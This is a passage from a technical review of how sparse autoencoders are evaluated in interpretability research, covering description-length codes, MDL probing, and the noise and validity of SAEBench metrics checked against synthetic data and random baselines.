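Description length favours the two simple latents when A and B are independent, and the split when they usually occur together. Sparsity favours the split in both cases. Description length switches to the split when A and B co-occur on about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

This is because encoding each latent separately wastes bits if one latent carries information about another. In the second case, B is 80% likely once the receiver knows that A is present, but the code for B is still based on a probability of 10%. For a given reconstruction, the shortest code therefore tends to have latents that fire independently. Independence is a reasonable goal and close to what disentanglement means, but independent latents are not necessarily easy to name. If A is "French" and B is "poetry", the latents that give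 the shortest code in the second case are "French poetry", "French except poetry" and "poetry except French", and a reader could easily miss the exceptions in the last two.

The same arithmetic applies to absorption. In the earlier example, 10% of tokens were about mammals and 2% were about pigs. The possible codes are:

| Latents | L0 | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mammal" and "pig", encoded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
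| "Mammal except pig" and "pig" | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Mammal", then "pig" only if "mammal" fires | 0.12 | 0.541 |

For an ordinary SAE, which has to use one of the top two codes, description length favours absorption just as sparsity does. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose the code in the bottom row, in which the sender mentions pigs only after saying that the token is about a mammal. They show that such a code is always shorter than the one with absorption. It keeps a complete "mammal" latent, and each tree of related latents can still be understood separately. But in this example it saves only about 0.002 bits per token, which other differences between two SAEs could easily obscure. The benefit also requires building the hierarchy into the SAE's design, rather than only measuring the description length of existing SAEs.

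### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They did the following:

1. Choose a tolerance for the reconstruction error, in this case a mean squared error of 0.015 on test images.
2. Train BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and L0s that all reach this error.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as possible without noticeably affecting the error. About 5 bits per active value were enough.
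4. Work out how often each latent takes each rounded value, calculate the entropies and add them up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, and at the extreme these began to look like principal components. The wide SAEs with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. Both had long codes, the narrow SAEs because there were many values to send and the wide ones because it took many bits to specify which latents were active. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest code, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

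All these SAEs had the same reconstruction error, so error couldn't have distinguished fragments from strokes or whole digits. L0 would have favoured whole digits. Description length favoured strokes, which most people would probably call the best parts, without using any definition of a stroke.

This is only one experiment, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged strokes to be more meaningful by looking at a sample of latents, without asking raters to name them. They also trained the SAEs on images rather than on a network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a short code reveals what a network represents. People can recognise a stroke at a glance, but it is much less obvious what the equivalent would be in layer 12 of a language model.

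The method also takes a lot of compute, because a researcher has to train many SAEs and keep only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding entropy to the training loss instead. They also noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where latents started to die. They didn't test this systematically, but checking for dead latents could be a way to tell that an SAE is too wide using less compute.

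### Codes made of blocks

In a larger test, *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length to assess whether a single direction is the right unit. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which one direction can't capture. An SAE needs many latents to cover the circle, one for each part. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks. A block switches on or off as a whole, and its directions can take any combination of values while it is on. A block with two or more dimensions can represent the entire circle.

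They needed something other than fidelity to choose the size of the blocks. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, with more active blocks and with larger blocks, so fidelity alone would always favour the largest. They used a code with four parts:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term is the code length needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The other terms are the code lengths for the values inside those blocks, for the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, and for the decoder, with the last divided by the number of tokens $N$. ($D$ is the decoder here, not the width.) Because the total includes the missed part, we can use it to compare SAEs with different reconstruction errors, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues had to train all their SAEs to the same error.

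The saving comes mainly from the first term. Suppose an ordinary SAE has 32,768 latents and 64 of them are active. Identifying the active ones takes about 664 bits. If the same directions are grouped in fours, there are 8,192 blocks, and identifying the 16 active ones takes about 164 bits. The sender transmits 64 values in both cases. The disadvantage is that when only one direction in a block is needed, the sender still has to transmit values for all four.

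The symbol $\delta$ is the amount of error to allow. To choose it, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and checked how well simple classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until the variance explained fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. Bits used to reconstruct the activation beyond what a task needs describe detail that the task doesn't use. This gives fidelity a clearer role than it has on the usual frontier, where more is always better.

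At an allowed error of 20%, blocks gave shorter codes than single directions at every width and sparsity level. The best size was two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

They also checked whether the blocks matched known concepts. For each class in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they looked for the single block or latent that best detected it. Three-dimensional blocks got higher F1 scores than ordinary latents at every sparsity level tested, and they fired on more coherent regions of the image. This is the best evidence beyond MNIST that a shorter code can come with better features. However, sparsity was measured by the number of active units, and a three-dimensional block can carry more information than a single latent, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information.

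In a test with synthetic data, blocks recovered known circles, spheres and other shapes much better than a TopK SAE. On average, blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, and the SAE explained about 53%. Fel and colleagues had generated the data in a way that matched the assumption behind blocks, so this mainly shows that blocks work when that assumption holds.

A shorter code also doesn't make a block easier to interpret than a latent. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, each SAE latent for curves responds to a narrow range of orientations, so "curve at about 40 degrees" is a good description of one. A single block covers all the orientations. The block better captures what the curves have in common, but its individual values have no fixed meaning, because rotating the axes inside the block leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues find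 the main axes of variation and show them as colours on the image. This works well for images, but it is less clear how to do it for text.

### Are short codes legible?

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length as a cheaper and less subjective alternative to interpretability ratings. But it measures how many bits it takes to transmit a latent's value, not how hard the latent is to explain to a person. A latent for "French" and a latent that fires on an unrecognisable mixture of inputs take the same number of bits if they fire equally often with the same range of values. Legibility depends on explaining the latents in words. Ayonrinde and colleagues say in a footnote that this would strictly require a further step, and that they treat the latents and their directions as explanations in themselves.

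There are still reasons to expect some connection. A short code has to reuse its latents across many inputs, which rules out latents that each memorise one example. It also makes latents independent, so a reader has fewer interactions to keep track of. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with synthetic data by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, in which the entropy of the code dipped (a "bounce") at the widths that matched the true number of features. If this held for language models, it would help researchers choose the width, which they can't do using fidelity.

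No one appears to have published a direct test on a language model. A researcher could take SAEs with the same fidelity, measure their description lengths, and see whether the ones with shorter codes get better automated interpretability or absorption scores. The existing evidence comes from images, and it isn't fully independent, since Pearce and Sharkey co-wrote both papers.

SAEBench would have been an obvious place for this test. Karvonen and colleagues write in their list of contributions that Ayonrinde, Karvonen and Rager "explored a minimum description length evaluation", but it isn't among the eight metrics or in the benchmark's current documentation. They don't appear to have published any results from it or explained why they left it out. One possible obstacle is that they trained their SAEs to reach particular L0s, so the errors vary, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues' method compares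 SAEs with the same error. The four-part code would avoid this problem.

### Sending labels instead of activations

Voita and Titov (2020) developed MDL probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because accuracy alone doesn't show why an ordinary probe succeeds. A probe can reach a high accuracy because the representation makes a concept easy to find, or because the probe had enough training data to memorise the answers.

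Description length can be explained with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's representation of every example, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the right label, Alice can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct but large when it is confident and wrong. Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the code also has to include what he needs to obtain it.

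In the online code, he trains it himself. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ classes. They both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

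where $x$ are the representations, $y$ are the labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time.

For example, suppose there are 800 texts, half of them in French. Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. In one representation, French is easy to find. In another, it is spread out, and the probe needs more examples to learn it:

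| Labels sent | Probability of right label, easy | Bits | Probability of right label, spread out | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 401–800 | 0.97 | 18 | 0.97 | 18 |
| Total | | 148 | | 256 |

(The probabilities are geometric averages.) By the end both probes predict equally well, so they would score the same on an accuracy test after training. Their codelengths differ because they also include the bits used to encode labels earlier in training, before the probes predicted that well.

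Voita and Titov tested this with control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang had introduced in 2019. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using representations from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. The random tags follow no pattern, so a probe can only memorise them.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Codelength, real task (kilobits) | Codelength, control (kilobits) |
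| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real parts of speech. This layer represents a word the same way wherever it occurs, so the probe can memorise the word's random tag but can't tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. The codelength was still shorter for the real task, because a probe can learn something general about nouns from a few examples but has to learn each word's random tag separately.

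Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at layer 0 with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but codelength was consistently shorter for layer 1.

A second method, the variational code, gave similar results. It directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. At layer 0, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. It ended up with 33 and 49 units for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. Predicting parts of speech therefore needed both less data and a smaller probe than predicting random tags.

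Codelength can also distinguish trained models from randomly initialised ones much more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov note that earlier studies had found probes on randomly initialised models to be surprisingly accurate. In another part-of-speech test, probes on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained ELMo and 95.7% with a version that had random weights above layer 0, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

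### Probing latents in bits

To apply this to an SAE, a researcher would give Alice and Bob the latents' values instead of the raw activations. The codelength for raw activations would be a natural baseline. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the label that the activation lacks. If the labels took fewer bits with the latents, the SAE must have made the concept easier to extract.

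Unlike *k*-sparse probing, MDL probing doesn't require a fixed number of latents. SAEBench's sparse probes use a fixed number of latents and 4,000 training texts, and are scored on their accuracy after training. The labels also help choose the latents, but the score doesn't count the information needed for that choice, although picking one latent out of 65,000 takes 16 bits. In MDL probing, Alice and Bob have to find the relevant latents from the labels sent so far, and until they do, each new label takes more bits to send.

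MDL probing would also penalise feature splitting less than *k*-sparse probing does. If an SAE had split "nurse" into five clear latents, an online probe could learn to use all five from a modest number of examples, and the codelength would be only slightly longer than with a single nurse latent. *K*-sparse probing is therefore still better for testing whether a concept has its own latent, but the codelength might be better for measuring how accessible the concept is. A researcher could also combine the two methods by reselecting the best *k* latents before each block.

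The stability that Voita and Titov found may not carry over to SAEs. Their probes received about a thousand numbers from ELMo, whereas an SAE may have 65,000 latents. A probe trained at first on only a few dozen labels could easily rely on latents that match those labels by chance. The codelength would then depend heavily on how strongly the probe's weights are penalised, and a wide SAE might get a longer codelength than a narrow one even if its latents were just as good.

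No published study seems to have tried MDL probing on SAE latents. The nearest equivalent is the option in sae-probes to train on scarce data, which measures accuracy at one early point on the learning curve rather than summing the prediction loss over the whole curve.

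## How far can the scores be trusted?

A score is useful for choosing between SAEs if repeated measurements of the same SAE roughly agree and if better SAEs score higher. Chanin checked both for six of SAEBench's metrics: the two versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Some did well, but two did so badly that he recommends dropping them. Other researchers have compared trained SAEs with partly random ones to find out how high an SAE can score without learning the model's features. On some metrics, the partly random SAEs can score nearly as high as the trained ones, though the parts that weren't random helped them.

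### Measuring one SAE five times

Most of the metrics involve random choices, such as which texts to train a probe on or which latents to describe. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
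| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

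The last column gives the smallest reliable difference between the scores of two SAEs measured once each. If both SAEs are equally good, their scores will differ by more than this only 5% of the time. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one score. With only five runs to estimate $s$, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, so the smallest reliable difference is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s$, or about $3.93\,s$.

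For TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as the other for the difference to be reliable. With 20 latents, the standard deviation was 0.016, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.063, which is larger than the score itself (0.045). The standard deviation was largest relative to the score with 10 latents, at 39%. Chanin repeated the test on three other SAEs and found much the same ranking of metrics, although for TPP with 20 latents on an SAE for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was only 3.5% of the score.

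In the earlier comparison, the narrower Gemma Scope SAE beat the wider one by 0.034 on the original sparse probing tasks with one latent, and this difference is probably real. It would be just too small to rely on if each score came from one run, but each is an average of five, which lowers the threshold. Chanin puts the threshold at about $1.0\,s$ for five runs and $1.6\,s$ for three, but his own formula gives about $1.5\,s$ and $2.3\,s$. Even at $1.5\,s$, the threshold for this comparison is only about 0.013.

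RAVEL's standard deviation of 0.001 is a little misleading, because the cause and isolation scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The average can be that steady only if one score rises whenever the other falls. Presumably the learned mask copies more latents in some runs than in others, which changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs the other attributes more. Anyone who cares mainly about one of the two scores can therefore expect much more noise.

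Much of the noise in automated interpretability scores comes from which 1,000 latents the test samples. When Chanin used the same latents every time, the standard deviation halved. A judge can score about 0.71 by always answering "None", so the useful range runs only from about 0.71 to 1, and the threshold of 0.016 is more than 5% of that range.

Low noise doesn't make a metric valid. The number of letters in an SAE's name would have no noise at all.

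### Following SAEs through training

An SAE should usually be better after a billion tokens of training than after a hundred million, so a good metric should rise as training proceeds. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training.

Scores rose for all four SAEs on automated interpretability, RAVEL's disentanglement measure and both versions of sparse probing. TPP rose when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, and for the Matryoshka SAEs when the test removed 50 latents or more. With 10 latents removed, SCR for one BatchTopK SAE fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, about twice the smallest reliable difference in the table above.

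Chanin treats these declines as proof that the metrics are faulty, but the declines may be real, because training can make an SAE worse in some respects. For example, gradient descent moves an SAE towards absorption, and a concept spread across many specific latents is harder to remove by deleting ten of them. To rule this out, we need SAEs whose true quality is known, which the synthetic test below provides.

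A metric should also give different scores to different SAEs. Chanin divided the spread in scores between the four SAEs by the random movement in scores from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio of 1, picking the better of two SAEs from a single checkpoint is roughly no better than chance. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the original sparse probing with one latent, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 1.0 and 0.7 for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores.

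Those four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often compare small variations on a design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes they used at each training step. He trained each version from three random seeds and split the variation in each metric into what was due to the version, the seed and the checkpoint. If a metric were pure noise, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance that the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation.

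Only 7 of 34 metrics passed that mark, counting each setting, such as each value of *k*, as a separate metric. Three of the seven measured how close the reconstruction is to the activation, and a fourth measured the share of latents that ever fire. The only measures of the features themselves that could reliably distinguish the versions were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

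Nine of the 34 metrics gave a different best version with each seed, fewer than the 13 or so (38%) expected if the best of the four versions were picked at random each time. The four versions may also have equally good features, in which case a metric that can't separate them is correct. MSE ranked them in the same order with every seed, so they do differ in fidelity, but that is little evidence that they differ in other ways.

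Agreement between metrics was higher when the SAEs differed more. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across the Matryoshka versions. Among the Matryoshka versions, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was negative (−0.4).

### Synthetic activations with known features

To check whether a metric tracks the truth, a researcher needs data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a large set of artificial activations for this purpose. Earlier synthetic experiments often used a handful of independent features. SynthSAEBench has 16,384, with many of the complications that researchers suspect in language models. It generates activations as follows:

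1. Choose 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and adjust them to reduce their overlap. On average, a direction's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15.
2. For each activation, draw a random number for every feature, with correlations between some of the numbers. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the commonest feature present about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%.
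3. Give each present feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
4. Apply the hierarchy. Most of the features belong to 128 family trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Remove any feature whose parent is absent, and if several children of the same parent are present, keep one of them.
5. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.

With $c_i$ for the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ for its direction and $b$ for a constant, the activation is

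$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

and an average of 34 features are present. This is almost exactly the structure that SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails here has little hope on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

They compare each SAE with the truth in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the decoder. It pairs every latent with a different true feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages the similarity:

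$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, and $w_j$ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent $j$. The other measure is an F1 score, which depends mainly on the encoder. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best and averages the results. If every decoder direction is exactly right, but each latent fires every time its feature occurs and equally often when it doesn't, the MCC is 1. Only half of the firings are correct, so the F1 score is 0.67. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.97.

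Chanin used this data to test sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0s, and built artificial versions of each benchmark's tasks. A probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is present. He then checked whether SAEs with a better MCC or F1 also got better benchmark scores, using rank correlation:

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
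| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing scores followed MCC fairly well, but with 16 latents they were too close to the maximum to separate the SAEs well. Almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

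SCR did about as well as sparse probing with 10 latents removed, but better SAEs got lower scores with 500 removed. The small SAEs in this test may exaggerate the reversal, because 500 latents are 12% of their total and less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, with the correct direction and activation value for each of the 4,096 most common features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it even with only 10 latents removed. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so most of the 10 removed represent other things. These results make it harder to argue that the fall in SCR scores during training reflects a real decline in quality.

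TPP with 10 latents was uncorrelated with MCC and had a strong negative correlation with F1. It correlated better with MCC (+0.42) when the tasks used rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent. A metric that works better on features the SAE doesn't have is probably measuring some side effect, such as how features mix.

Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability this way because artificial activations come with no text to describe, and he couldn't test RAVEL because there is no language model to edit. Both metrics gave reasonably consistent scores on repeat runs, and those scores rose during training, but an arbitrary function of the latents could do the same.

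The audit has other limits. The training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B and three seeds, the minimum for separating seed noise from real differences. The Matryoshka versions may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. Chanin also varied the synthetic data in three ways and found that SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, but he used only five trained SAEs for each variation, too few to measure a correlation at all precisely.

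Nobody knows how closely the synthetic data resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of features, how often they occur together and how much they overlap, and they made every feature a straight direction. They say the data could also lack phenomena that nobody has thought of. Failure on the synthetic data is a reason to doubt a metric, but a metric that passes could still fail on a real model.

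### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that shouldn't do well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in the normal way except that they set part of each one to random values and restricted or prevented any change to it. They used three versions:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, so the SAE has to describe activations using directions that nobody learned.
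- Frozen Encoder: the encoder directions are random, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

If the standard metrics detect meaningful features, a normal SAE should beat all three easily. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

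| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. The test had equal numbers of texts that did and didn't activate each latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

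No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches the fully trained SAE on every metric. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric. The Frozen Decoder came close on sparse probing, but its RAVEL score of 0.55 is barely above the 0.5 that an SAE can get by copying no latents. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did well on RAVEL and automated interpretability but lost 0.06 on sparse probing.

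The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So every latent can move a long way towards a real feature, and its encoder is free to learn as usual. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature is practically zero, but their calculation requires a close match, and a latent with a similarity of 0.6 has already learned a good deal about the feature.

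Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The tighter limit reduced the variance explained from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. The fully frozen versions are the cleaner test, though one half of each SAE still learned from real activations. The Frozen Decoder's directions in the table above also contained some information about the activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the activations' overall spread. This raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57.

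The trained SAEs usually beat the baselines. Across two models, two designs and several baselines, with three seeds each, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at RAVEL in 20 of 30. Some of the ties on RAVEL are uninformative because even the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which left the baselines almost no room to score lower.

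Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, an average of 20 of them present at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

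With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, this space is much more crowded than SynthSAEBench. Among that many random directions, the most similar pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so Donoho and Elad's recovery guarantee holds only when a single feature is active. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible anyway, so the other designs failed at a solvable problem. But TopK had no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as other designs' frozen versions did to theirs. Recovery rates from synthetic data may therefore be little help in choosing a design for a language model.

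### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way on randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

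They then trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored the latents mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, SAEs from the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the control was close to chance. The control result suggests that the judge wasn't relying on a shortcut in the test's layout. In the smallest models, SAEs from the trained version scored clearly higher than those from the random version.

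A random model can produce understandable latents because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network keeps much of that structure. If an activation is $Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ holds their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still find $z$. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random nonlinear network could make its input look even sparser.

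However, the latents from random models were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. A latent that fires only on the word "Paris" is easy to describe, so a high score for it is correct, but the score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about Paris.

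Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAEBench and found a clearer difference between trained and random models. The type of test may partly explain this, because the marks in fuzzing make single-word latents especially easy to judge, and SAEBench's detection test has no marks. But Heap and colleagues report similar detection scores for trained and random models with up to a billion parameters, so the type of test can't be the whole explanation.

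The choice of baseline also affects the size of the gap. Pythia's weights from before training gave results less like the trained model's than the copies with matched means and variances did, so using them would show a larger gap. A gap of a few percentage points looks small beside the distance to a control that scored near chance, which is the comparison Heap and colleagues made, but it would be large beside the repeat-run noise in SAEBench's automated interpretability score.

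Other researchers have found clear gaps between trained and random models in special cases. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and others, in which automated interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the 2024 work on chess models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparsity to pass on.

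### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, training it again should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart across seeds. Latents also varied with the seed in three language models and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

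The other 70% may still be meaningful. The model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, with each SAE finding a different selection of them. If the selections were random, two sets of 131,000 would overlap by 30% if the model had about 440,000 features. But SAEs learn common features first, so the real number could be quite different. Alternatively, each SAE may split and absorb the same features in its own way. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as one practical way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

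None of SAEBench's metrics measures how much an SAE's latents depend on the random seed, since each one scores a single SAE. Two SAEs with mostly different latents could score the same on every metric. If an auditor finds no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because an SAE trained with another seed might have had one.

### What a random baseline can show

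The random baselines differ in what they leave for training to do, so a high score means something different for each:

| What is random | What is still trained | What a high score would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language model | The SAE | The metric doesn't require features that the model learned |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | The rest of the SAE, and the language model | The metric doesn't require both parts to be learned |
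| The whole SAE | The language model | The metric requires only a trained model and many latents |

Chanin tried the version in the bottom row, and his untrained SAE did worse than the trained one on all six metrics. On automated interpretability it scored 0.69, about what a judge would get by always answering "None", compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE. On RAVEL it scored 0.29 compared with 0.70. So training does affect these scores. Korznikov and colleagues got their surprisingly good results from SAEs that had learned something, even if not the directions or firing patterns that people usually interpret.

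If a baseline scores high, the same score from a trained SAE is not enough to prove that its latents are meaningful, because two SAEs can get the same accuracy for different reasons. The baseline's score doesn't show that the trained SAE's latents are meaningless, either. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random model contains, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

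Defenders of SAEs could also reply that latents are meant to work in groups, so judging them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues answer that trained SAEs had only a modest lead when a probe could use five latents. In the BatchTopK example above, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best frozen one 0.80. They add that people usually label and edit latents individually, so an SAE whose latents made sense only in groups would be much less useful. That is a fair point about how people use SAEs, but the lead with five latents is bigger than it looks, because the trained SAE made about a quarter fewer mistakes.

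It therefore helps to report a score with its baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap for each metric separately, with several seeds if possible. An untrained SAE would be a useful additional baseline because making one takes almost no compute. In Chanin's test of sparse probing with five latents, an untrained SAE achieved about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

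## Does fidelity rise and fall with the other scores?

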